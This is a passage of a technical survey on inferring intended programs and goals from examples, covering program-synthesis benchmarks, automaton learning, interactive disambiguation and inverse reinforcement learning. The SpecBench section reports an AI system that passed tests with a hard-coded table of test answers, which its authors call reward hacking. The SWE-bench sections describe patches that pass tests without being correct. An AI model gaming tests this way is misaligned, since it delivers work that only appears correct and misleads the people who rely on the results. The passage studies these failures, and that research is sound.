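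Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the language model's probabilities directly. Before any further examples arrive, each program has the probability that the model gives it. Each new example eliminates the programs that contradict it, and the probabilities of the remaining programs are scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to 1. In the error guarantee for short codes, a probability of 1 in 1,024 has the same effect as a 10-bit code, so the model's probabilities can replace the code.

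Chan and Cotterell tested this on *CodeARC* (2025), a collection of 1,114 Python functions that a model has to reconstruct from a few examples and from querying the function on other inputs. With ten starting examples, Qwen2.5-32B reconstructed 29.9% of the functions when it chose the inputs itself and 41.5% with their method. The method slightly lowered Ministral-8B's score. All six models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

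Chan and Cotterell prove a more general result about how the method fails. They group programs that agree on a fixed sample of inputs. If every answer is informative enough, the method returns the wrong group exactly when some group that started out more probable than the right one also fits every answer. This was common in their experiments because the models were overconfident. The most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied.

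Even the scores on such a test depend on what counts as the intended program. In one CodeARC case, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are different. A model's version, which compares the items in pairs, fitted all the examples the model had. CodeARC rejected it because the hidden function crashes on certain kinds of item and the model's version doesn't, though few people who asked for such a function would want the crash.

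The entries a user hasn't filled in can provide some evidence too. Natarajan and colleagues note that a program that returns nothing for many of them is probably not the one the user wants. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) also uses the test inputs to help choose a program when the examples are too few to determine one.

### Tests as an incomplete specification

Programmers more often describe what they want in words and check the result with tests. A typical test pairs an input with its expected output, so it is another kind of example. A program that passes every test fits these examples, but it may not be the one the programmer intended.

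The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how often a program that passes the tests differs from the intended one. An AI system writes a *patch*, a change to the code, for each of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark checks each patch with tests from the developers' own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches from three systems. Of these, 7.8% failed other developer tests that the benchmark doesn't run, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix on some input. A difference isn't always an error, but they estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

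One of these patches was for a geometry program that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The patch made the program skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. The false alarm disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found more errors by having language models write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 patches failed to convert a password to text, but passed the original test because it only tried passwords that were already text. Yu and colleagues point out that developers write such tests to check one particular fix,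 not to separate all correct fixes from incorrect ones.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. One test required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were also faulty.

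It is easier to prove that a test is too weak than that it is too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains that a wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. If a patch fails, it might be wrong, or it might be correct and the test too strict, so someone has to interpret the description to decide which.

Larger programs leave more room for error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 30 projects, from a small file reader to an operating system, each with a full description and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, which the description also required. Nearly all the systems passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap reached 21 percentage points on projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on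 projects of over 25,000 lines, where a system passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

One system's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers, which is the rote learning that the definition of an Occam algorithm rules out. Zhao and colleagues' name for the whole gap, "reward hacking", seems too broad, because a system that tried to build every feature properly but failed to make them work together would show the same gap.

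A complete logical specification would avoid the problem, if somebody could write one. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, use a language model only to guide a search for programs that meet such a specification. Their method solved 30 of 32 tasks, and they proved all 30 solutions correct. The model alone solved none, and the best search without a model solved 22. A bad guess by the model slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer, as long as the specification is complete. An incomplete specification might require only that inserting an item into a list gives a list containing that item, and a program that deletes everything else would also meet it.

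### How a wrong guess comes to light

A user discovers that a program is wrong when it mishandles an input and somebody notices. A crash or an empty cell is easy to notice. "Los" is fairly easy to notice in a column of cities, unless the column has 10,000 rows and the first Los Angeles address is near the end. "Ms. Simon" looks correct to anyone who doesn't know Simon.

More attempts don't help if no test reveals the fault. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 tasks, a model could revise its programs after seeing the visible test results. All its first attempts passed, so it revised nothing, but five failed the hidden tests.

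A model can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. *FeatureArc* (2026) followed AI systems as they added features to a program in stages. Even when the previous stage was correct, 28.7% of the stages that passed the system's own tests failed hidden tests. When the previous stage was faulty, the figure was 75.5%. Among failures where the system had tested every stated requirement, just over half came from faulty logic or a misreading of the description.

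Such tests can also be too weak. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) planted faults in working programs to see which ones the tests caught. The best system wrote a test that ran successfully in 82.8% of cases, but in only 33.8% did its test catch every planted fault that the developers' test caught. One test caught 10 of 110 faults.

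Software that keeps several candidate programs can compare their outputs and ask the user about rows where they disagree. It would flag the Los Angeles address in the first table if one candidate counts words and another uses commas. It would miss the address with three commas if every candidate copied the text up to the last comma.

If the firm relies on complaints to find the expense assistant's mistakes, it will tend to find the rules that are too strict and keep the ones that are too generous. An employee whose valid claim is rejected has a reason to complain, and the manager can then correct the rule, but an employee who is paid for an invalid claim has no such reason and may not know that anything went wrong.

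## Getting better evidence from questions, chosen examples and visible steps

The firm can improve the evidence it gives the assistant instead of waiting for complaints. The manager can pick claims that show her policy clearly, answer the assistant's questions, or let it watch her work. Better evidence can greatly reduce the number of examples the assistant needs. It can also reduce the computing time, which is the bigger obstacle for some kinds of rule.

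### When a rule exists but is too hard to find

Suppose each claim has a history of signatures and edits, and the manager pays it only if the last two events were signatures. A *finite automaton* can apply this policy. It is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one event at a time, changing state as it reads, and accepts or rejects according to the state it ends in. Three states are enough here: zero, one, and two or more signatures since the last edit.

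It is easy to build an automaton that fits a file of labelled histories. One way, described in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), is to make a tree with a branch for every history. But the tree can be as large as the file, and it gives no useful answer for a new history. If we prefer simplicity, we might look instead for the smallest automaton that fits the file, meaning the one with the fewest states. Gold proved in 1978 that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

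Settling for an automaton that is only roughly the smallest doesn't help. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that no efficient method can keep the number of states within a fixed power of the minimum, such as its square or cube, unless all those other problems have efficient solutions too.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a learner can't avoid the problem by returning another kind of rule, such as a neural network, as long as certain encryption methods are secure. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) explains that learning small automata even slightly better than guessing is as hard as breaking RSA encryption. With RSA, anyone can encrypt a message using a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make any number of labelled examples by encrypting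 her own messages and pairing each encrypted message with one bit of the original. If the encrypted messages are in a suitable format, a fairly small automaton can compute that bit, so a learner that could find the automaton would break the encryption.

By the counting argument for finite classes, about 1.45 million random histories contain enough information for the attacker to learn any 1,000-state automaton with two kinds of event to within 1% error, with 99% confidence. The difficulty is finding the rule that those histories determine. These are worst-case results, though, and many automata that people use in practice may be much easier to learn.

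### Claims chosen by a teacher

A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fit that rule and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule.

The four claims that identified "receipt attached and within budget" form a teaching set. Two are approved and differ on every irrelevant feature, and two are rejected, each lacking a different requirement. Three claims would not be enough, because each requirement needs its own rejected claim to rule out the checklist that omits it, and a single approved claim can't show that the other 18 features don't matter. A checklist that specifies all 20 features needs one approved claim and 20 rejected ones, so the teaching dimension of the class is 21.

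By comparison, the general bound required about 2,660 random claims, and that many would guarantee only a low error. A file of random claims may not contain the comparison that matters, such as a late claim that the manager approved, but a manager who chooses the examples can include one.

To choose the four claims, she has to know which features affect her decisions, and people often can't say. She may also have to invent claims, because a real file is unlikely to contain two approved claims that differ in 18 ways. And she has to know which rules the assistant considers. Suppose that, without telling her, the programmers also let it consider every rule made up of a checklist and an exception for a single claim. For each possible claim, there is now a rule that differs from her policy on that claim alone, so she would have to label all 1,048,576 claims to rule out every exception. The bound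 for random claims would rise only from about 2,660 to about 4,040, because a rule that is wrong about only one of the million or so possible claims usually still has a low error.

A *characteristic set* is a set of examples that leads a particular learner to the right rule and keeps it there however many more correct examples it receives. The set depends on the learner as well as the class of rules. For an assistant that always picks the narrowest checklist that fits, the manager's two approved claims are a characteristic set.

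Characteristic sets also make it easy to find the smallest automaton, which is hard to do from an arbitrary file. According to Papazov and Flammarion, Gold showed in 1978 that an efficient learner can recover machines of this kind from characteristic sets of moderate size. For the policy about signatures, such a set could include a history that leads to each state, and continuations that show which states are different. For example, after one more signature the manager will pay a claim that already had one, but not a claim that had none. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this guarantee fails if the histories can come only from a restricted source, as they might if the manager could use only real claims.

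### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton by asking two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the manager would pay a claim with a particular history. An *equivalence query* shows her a complete automaton and asks whether it matches her policy. If it doesn't, she must give a counterexample, a history that the automaton gets wrong.

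L* doesn't need to know the number of states in advance. With s for a signature and e for an edit, it can learn the manager's policy as follows:

1. It asks about a claim with no history, and about s and e. She wouldn't pay any of them, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
2. She replies that this is wrong and gives ss as a counterexample, because she would pay a claim with two signatures.
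3. L* asks about se, sss and sse. So far, s looks the same as no history, since she pays neither. But one more signature makes s payable and leaves the claim with no history unpayable, so they must be different states.
4. L* therefore adds a column to its table for what happens after one more signature, and asks four more questions to fill it in.

| History | Would she pay now? | Would she pay after one more signature? |
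|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| s | no | yes |
| ss | yes | yes |
| e | no | no |
| se | no | no |
| sss | yes | yes |
| sse | no | no |

The answers form three different patterns, so L* creates three states. The table also shows how events change the state. For example, sse has the same answers as no history, so an edit sends a claim with two signatures back to the start. L* proposes this automaton and the manager confirms it, after ten membership queries and two equivalence queries.

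Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning a policy that needs n states takes at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows only moderately with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. This doesn't contradict the results about encryption, because the attacker there can't ask membership queries. To ask them, she would have to get the holder of the secret key to decrypt messages of her choice.

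L* needs both kinds of question. Suppose the manager pays a claim only if it has one particular sequence of 20 signatures and edits. An automaton with 22 states can apply this policy, but a learner with only membership queries might have to try about a million sequences before finding the right one.

### Why a person can't answer an equivalence query

The manager can say whether she would pay a particular claim, but to answer an equivalence query truthfully, she would have to compare an automaton with her own policy on infinitely many histories. A computer could do this if she had already written her policy as an automaton, but then nobody would need to learn it. When she says that a proposal is right, she means only that she hasn't thought of a counterexample.

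One substitute is random testing, in which L* checks each proposal on random histories that she labels and treats any disagreement as a counterexample. With error and risk both set to 1%, the first proposal needs about 530 histories, the second about 600, and each later one about 69 more than the one before. But this is PAC learning, so a policy that passes could still be wrong about rare histories.

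A program can answer equivalence queries if it has a formal statement of what counts as correct. *Counterexample-guided synthesis*, the method used by the tools that Padhi and colleagues tested, relies on this. Suppose the firm has an old, complicated program for approving claims and wants a checklist that makes the same decisions. The synthesiser first proposes "approve everything", and the checker finds that the old program rejects a claim with no receipt. The synthesiser then proposes "receipt attached", and the checker finds a rejected claim that has a receipt but is over budget. The synthesiser next proposes "receipt attached and within budget", and the checker proves that this agrees with the old program on every claim. Each wrong proposal produces an example chosen to correct it, so a few examples can be as useful as thousands of random ones.

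Without a formal statement of the intended function, software can still ask the user about a *distinguishing input*, an input on which two candidates give different outputs. The user's answer eliminates at least one of them.

For checklists, the assistant can start from one approved claim, change one answer at a time and ask the manager whether she would still approve it. If she wouldn't, that answer is a requirement. This takes 20 questions. No method can guarantee fewer, because 2²⁰ checklists fit the approved claim, and in the worst case each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of those that remain. The manager could teach the policy with four claims only because she already knew it.

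When all the remaining candidates agree on every possible input, the assistant can stop without making an equivalence query. Its answer is then exact if the intended rule was among the original candidates.

### Asking questions that people can answer

People may misjudge unusual examples, and typing out a whole table or checking a photograph of a crowd takes effort. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that instead asks multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour.

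In one example, Alice wants software to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph to show what she wants, but her edit also fits programs that blur everyone who isn't smiling or everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph of three people: Alice, who is blonde and smiling, a smiling person who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling. It asks who should remain unblurred. If Alice chooses "only Alice", she rules out the programs that depend on smiles or hair colour without editing another photograph.

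Socrates builds each question by searching for a simple condition on inputs that makes as many pairs of candidate programs as possible behave differently. It groups the programs by what they do under that condition and merges the groups into a few options of roughly equal size, so that any answer eliminates a large share of the candidates. A counterexample-guided search finds a short logical description of each option, and a language model translates the question into English.

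Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks that involved tables, structured data files, image editing and image search. Socrates found the intended program every time. The two competing methods for tables and data files succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of those tasks, and the competing method for images succeeded on 85.5%. The competing methods chose their questions from a fixed set of inputs and stopped when the remaining candidate programs agreed on all of those inputs. Most of their failures happened because the remaining programs agreed on that set but differed on other inputs.

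The perfect score depended on the intended program always being among the candidates and on a computer answering every question correctly. In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the correct output for an input. One wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended program. If mistakes were independent, a person with 88.5% accuracy would get through five questions without an error only 54% of the time, and a person with 64.1% accuracy 11% of the time. A tool for real users probably needs to repeat some questions or let people take back an answer.

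Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, apply distinguishing inputs to computer networks. A network device often handles traffic by applying the first matching rule in a list. An engineer may describe a new rule perfectly without saying where it belongs in the list. The expense assistant would face the same problem if its list began with "reject claims without a receipt" and the manager asked it to add "approve claims signed by a director". A director's signature would make up for a missing receipt only if the new rule came first.

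Their tool, Clarify, has a language model write the new rule on its own. It then shows the engineer an input whose result depends on which of two positions in the list the rule takes, and asks which result she wants. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions, so in principle seven questions are enough to place a rule among 100 others that overlap with it.

Such overlaps are common in practice. Of 11,088 access lists on one university's network, 37.7% contained overlapping rules with different actions. The figure fell to 18.6% when Mondal and colleagues excluded overlaps where one rule was a special case of the other. In a large cloud network, 69 of 237 lists contained overlaps, and 48 of these had more than 20.

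Mondal and colleagues have tested Clarify only on a small artificial network. Clarify set up three routers with 17 questions to the user, and the language model wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. The prototype could place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list, so the test doesn't show how well the search works on long lists. But the approach makes the questions easier, because the engineer's description already settles everything except the rule's position.

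### Watching how the answer is produced

The assistant could also learn by watching the manager work. If she opens only the receipt and budget fields before approving a claim, the other 18 features can't have affected that decision. A record of such visible steps is called a *trace*.

Papazov and Flammarion study what traces and running times add to input-output pairs. A rough upper bound on running time lets a learner identify any computable function. This bound can be as crude as the number of seconds a robot counts between typing a question and seeing the answer. The learner gives each candidate program a time limit based on the bound, and gradually raises the limit in case the candidate runs more slowly than the original program.

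For traces, Papazov and Flammarion model the program as a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The learner sees every symbol the machine reads or writes and every move along the tape, but not the machine's internal state. They compare the learner to a student who can see the blackboard but not what is happening in the teacher's brain.

The part of the machine that decides what to do next has finitely many states. It reads symbols from the tape and outputs actions, so a trace is a set of input-output examples for a finite-state machine. The learner can try all such machines in a fixed order and choose the first one that reproduces every trace it has seen. It checks each machine step by step against a finite trace, so it never has to wait for a program that might run forever.

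This makes all computable functions learnable in the limit, but the method is extremely slow because the number of machines to check grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no learner can have small characteristic sets for all these functions, even with traces. No program can even calculate, from a description of the machine, an upper bound on the total length of the examples the learner will need.

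The proof uses pairs of policies that can look the same until claims become very long. For any computer program P, both policies run P for as many steps as the claim has characters. If P hasn't stopped by then, both policies finish in the same way and give the same decision. If it has stopped, one policy approves the claim and the other rejects it. When P takes a billion steps to stop, the policies give the same decisions and show the same visible steps on every claim of fewer than a billion characters. If someone could calculate how long the examples needed to be, she could solve the halting problem by comparing the two policies on all claims up to that length to find out whether P ever stops.

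Both policies in the proof run quickly, so limiting the assistant to fast programs wouldn't exclude them. But the result concerns the total length of the examples, and one very long claim would be enough to distinguish these two policies. Papazov and Flammarion leave open whether an efficient learner could always succeed with a modest number of examples if some could be very long. They also report a more encouraging result from 2024, in which Eran Malach showed that a simple model that predicts one symbol at a time can PAC-learn any computable function on fixed-length inputs if its training examples include the intermediate steps.

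All these results assume that the visible steps produced the answer. If the manager decides by instinct and writes down her reasons afterwards, the assistant gets a trace of how she justifies decisions, which may differ from how she makes them.

### Marks that make positive examples enough

Traces can also make up for a lack of rejected examples. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (2026) adds traces to Gold's positive-only data, so each example comes with the steps by which a machine accepted it. For a finite automaton, these are the states it passed through. According to *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026), the learner can identify any set that a finite automaton accepts with these traces, and similar results hold for more powerful machines, including Turing machines.

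An automaton has finitely many states and moves, and every one that matters eventually appears in an example, so a learner that maps the ones it has seen will at some point have a complete map. Suppose an automaton reads a spending claim one pound at a time. If there is no limit on claims, it must eventually return to a state it has already visited, whereas if there is a limit, it must keep moving to new states until it reaches the limit. The trace of states therefore shows whether there is a limit, which the learner could never establish from paid amounts alone.

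Few people could list every internal state, and comments in computer code or notes in the margin of a claim contain far less detail. Charikar and colleagues show that much simpler marks are enough. Each symbol in an example is marked with the number of different symbols that could come next and still lead to an acceptable example, plus one if the example would be acceptable if it ended there. If the examples use k different symbols, there are at most k + 1 different marks.

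Suppose again that the assistant reads an amount one pound at a time, and that the limit is £5. After each of the first four pounds, the mark is 2, because the manager would pay that amount and also one pound more. After the fifth, the mark is 1, because the manager would pay £5 but not £6. With no limit, every mark is 2. The assistant can guess "no limit" until it sees a 1, and then it knows the exact limit. The same method works for any list of sets. Whenever one set contains another, some member of the smaller set is marked differently under the two, so the learner eventually rejects a set that is too broad.

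Although the examples are all positive, these marks help because they show what the manager would reject. A mark of 1 on a £5 claim means that she wouldn't have paid £6.

In a second paper, *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), the same three researchers reduce the extra information to one bit per example, provided that all the sets are infinite. Every example is either red or blue. For each pair of rules where one is broader than the other, the designer of the code picks a different example that both rules accept. That example is red if the narrower rule is correct and blue if the broader one is. All other examples are blue. When the learner sees a chosen example in red, it knows that the broader rule is wrong.

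The designer of this code needs to know every rule the learner might consider. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single code can work for every possible list of rules, but that the usual kinds of explicit construction cannot produce such a code with a fixed number of colours. The theorem shows how little extra information a learner needs in principle, but it gives no reason to think that a manager's ordinary comments contain that information.

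Even very detailed notes on examples don't always make a rule easy to compute. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider notes that state, at every point in an accepted example, which next symbols could still lead to acceptance and whether the example could end there. For the original expense policy, though, one approved claim with such notes is enough. The notes on its 20 answers show that "no" would have ruled out approval at the receipt and budget questions, and that either answer could still have led to approval at the others.

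A small change to the form makes almost all the notes useless. Suppose the form ends with a box marked "override", and ticking it approves the claim whatever the other answers are. Approval is then still possible after any answer to the earlier questions, so the notes on those questions are the same for every claim. Only the note about the last box is informative. It shows whether the manager would have approved the claim without the override, which is the label the assistant would have had in an ordinary file of decisions. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this construction to prove that automata are as hard to learn with the notes as without them, so the limits based on encryption still apply.

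## Inferring the goals of a demonstrator assumed to be rational

Very different goals can fit a complete record of the finance manager's decisions. This is true even if we infer her goals using the simplest assumption, which is that she is rational, perhaps with occasional slips.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step an agent is in some *state* and chooses an *action*, which together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of it taking each action. A *reward function* gives a score r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

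The agent wants a high total reward, but later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected discounted total from every state.

Suppose someone moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step she can stay where she is or press a switch that takes her to the other room. She gets a reward of 1 whenever she stays in A and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Her optimal policy is to stay in A and to switch from B. This policy is worth 10 from A and 9 from B, because from B the rewards begin one step later.

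### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring the reward function behind observed behaviour, rather than finding a good policy for a given reward function, as in reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

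For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of starting in each state and following the observed policy. The condition therefore means the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to her policy.

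Setting every reward to zero satisfies this condition for any policy, because every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward that fits the behaviour and makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This is an inductive bias, like FlashFill's preference for some programs over others, and it may not select the demonstrator's real reward.

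A learner that only has to imitate someone in familiar conditions can copy her policy and ignore her reward. The reward becomes useful when conditions change. In room B, the policy is "press the switch". If the switch breaks and somebody opens a door between the rooms, the policy no longer helps, but a learner that knows she wants to stay in A can tell that she should use the door. A reward function can also help a learner do better than a clumsy demonstrator.

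### What noisy behaviour leaves open

People don't always choose the best action. A common model called *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that they choose better actions more often. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. In room A, staying has a value of 10 and switching has a value of 8.1, so with β = 1 she stays 87% of the time.

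The slips make it possible to reject the all-zero reward, since an agent with that reward would choose each action half the time. The frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. But they don't show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains.

We can use this gap to change the rewards without changing the behaviour. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and replace r(s, a) with

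r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E means the expected value. This is *potential shaping*. The agent in effect pays the potential of each state as she leaves it and receives the discounted potential of the state she enters. Over time these payments cancel, apart from the one for the state where she started. Every action available in state s therefore loses the same amount of value, Φ(s), and the differences between actions stay the same.

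Suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| Long-run value, true reward | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Long-run value, shaped reward | 10 | 8.1 | −1.9 | −1 |

Under either reward, staying in A is worth 1.9 more than switching, and switching from B is worth 0.9 more than staying. The two rewards therefore give the same optimal policy and the same frequency of every slip, so we couldn't tell them apart however long we watched her in these rooms.

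The identification theorem concerns agents who maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, a model known as *maximum causal entropy*. In a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two reward functions r(s, a) produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of choices such as when to replace a bus engine. Economists attributed the apparent randomness in such choices to private influences they couldn't observe, but Kang shows that, with suitable settings, their model and maximum causal entropy predict exactly the same behaviour.

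### When the environment changes

Now suppose the switch in A stops working, so that pressing it leaves her in A. She should still stay, which is worth 10 under her true reward. The shaped reward gives 9 for pressing the switch in A, so an assistant that maximises it will press the switch for ever. This is worth 90 under the shaped reward but nothing under her true reward.

The failure depends on whether the learner assigns the reward of 9 to pressing the switch in A or to arriving in B. If the reward were for arriving in B, a press that left her in A would earn nothing, and the assistant would stay. While the switch worked, pressing it in A always took her to B, so the learner couldn't tell from her behaviour which of the two earned the reward.

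Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a separate ambiguity that arises when rewards also depend on the next state. A learner can then move reward between an action's possible next states, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. They prove that if the probabilities of moving between states change for even one action in one state, no learner can guarantee that the reward it inferred still leads to the right behaviour.

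Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. If an assistant uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.5, its best plan from A is to switch to B and stay there, which earns no true reward. If Φ(B) were 10, lowering γ from 0.9 to only 0.89 would do no harm. But her behaviour is consistent with a potential of any size, and if Φ(B) were 1,000, the same change would send the assistant to B.

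### Watching the same person in several environments

Amin and Singh propose reducing the ambiguity about an agent's rewards by observing her in several environments. They assume that she always acts optimally and that her rewards depend only on the state. Some ambiguity would remain after any number of experiments, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to every reward never changes what she does. They consider this ambiguity harmless, like the choice between measuring money in dollars or cents.

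Observing the agent in altered environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. She may value only x, or she may also value square y and pass through it when that requires no detour. The experimenter then adds walls to change the distances. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, she must value y, and the experimenter can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

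An experimenter who could design any environment would need surprisingly few:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose, in each pair, between remaining in one state and moving to the other. The preferred states go through to the next round, until one remains. A similar contest finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between remaining there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds, halving the uncertainty each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. The odds then give the state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

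One environment can test many states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01. The all-zero reward still fits every result, so this guarantee applies only to an agent who cares about something.

Amin and Singh call this much control over a person's surroundings unrealistic. They also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments, who at each step picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. This strategy resembles asking a user about an input on which candidate programs disagree, and it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible one. In simulated mazes with 100 squares, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 on some square.

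Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a learner can recover the reward of the identification theorem's noisy agents, up to an added constant, from their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. A wrong reward fits the behaviour in both environments only if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping in each, and when the environments are sufficiently different, the only such difference is a constant.

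The broken switch is such a second environment. While it worked, shaping changed the reward for pressing it in A by 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A). Now that it leads back to A, the change would have to be 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A). The same change can fit both environments only if the two potentials are equal, in which case shaping adds the same amount to every reward. We could therefore tell her reward from the shaped one by watching her with the broken switch. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would leave the switch alone 73% of the time, whereas someone with the shaped reward would press it almost every time.

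One change reveals much less in a larger world. In a building with 100 rooms, a single switch that leads to a different room would show only that two of the 100 potentials are equal. Changing the discount factor is even harder, since people can't adopt a new one on request. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity remains even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person can actively help a machine work out her reward, as long as they work on a single task.

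Economists often avoid needing a second environment by assuming they already know the reward for one action in every state. Kang calls this action the *anchor action*. In the bus study, it was replacing the engine, and the researchers put the replacement cost into the model themselves. If we know that pressing the switch earns nothing in either room, both potentials must be zero and the true reward is the only one left.

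Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the learner only has to explain behaviour in the original environment. But a false anchor can give a misleading reward. If we wrongly assumed that staying earns nothing in either room, we would infer a reward of −10 for switching from A and 9 for switching from B. These rewards fit all her behaviour, but if the switch in B stopped working, an assistant with these rewards would press it for ever, even if a door to A were open.

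Researchers have also tried to separate reward from potential using a single environment. In *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, using a score with separate parts for the reward and the potential. Kang shows that this separation is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action in a given state always has the same result, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact solution.

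### How accurate the model of the demonstrator has to be

All these methods rely on a model of how the demonstrator's reward leads to her behaviour. Skalse and Abate examine the three most common models. For each, they work out what behaviour in a single environment leaves undetermined about the reward, and which errors in the model a learner can tolerate.

| Assumed demonstrator | What her behaviour leaves open | Errors that still give the right optimal policy | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
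|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Everything except which actions are best | None | None, since even perfect data usually leave the ranking open |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among next states | Any error about her slips, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximises reward plus unpredictability | The same as for Boltzmann | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

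Under the two noisy models, every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. With the Boltzmann model, the learner can also be quite wrong about how often the demonstrator makes mistakes and still find the right optimal policy.

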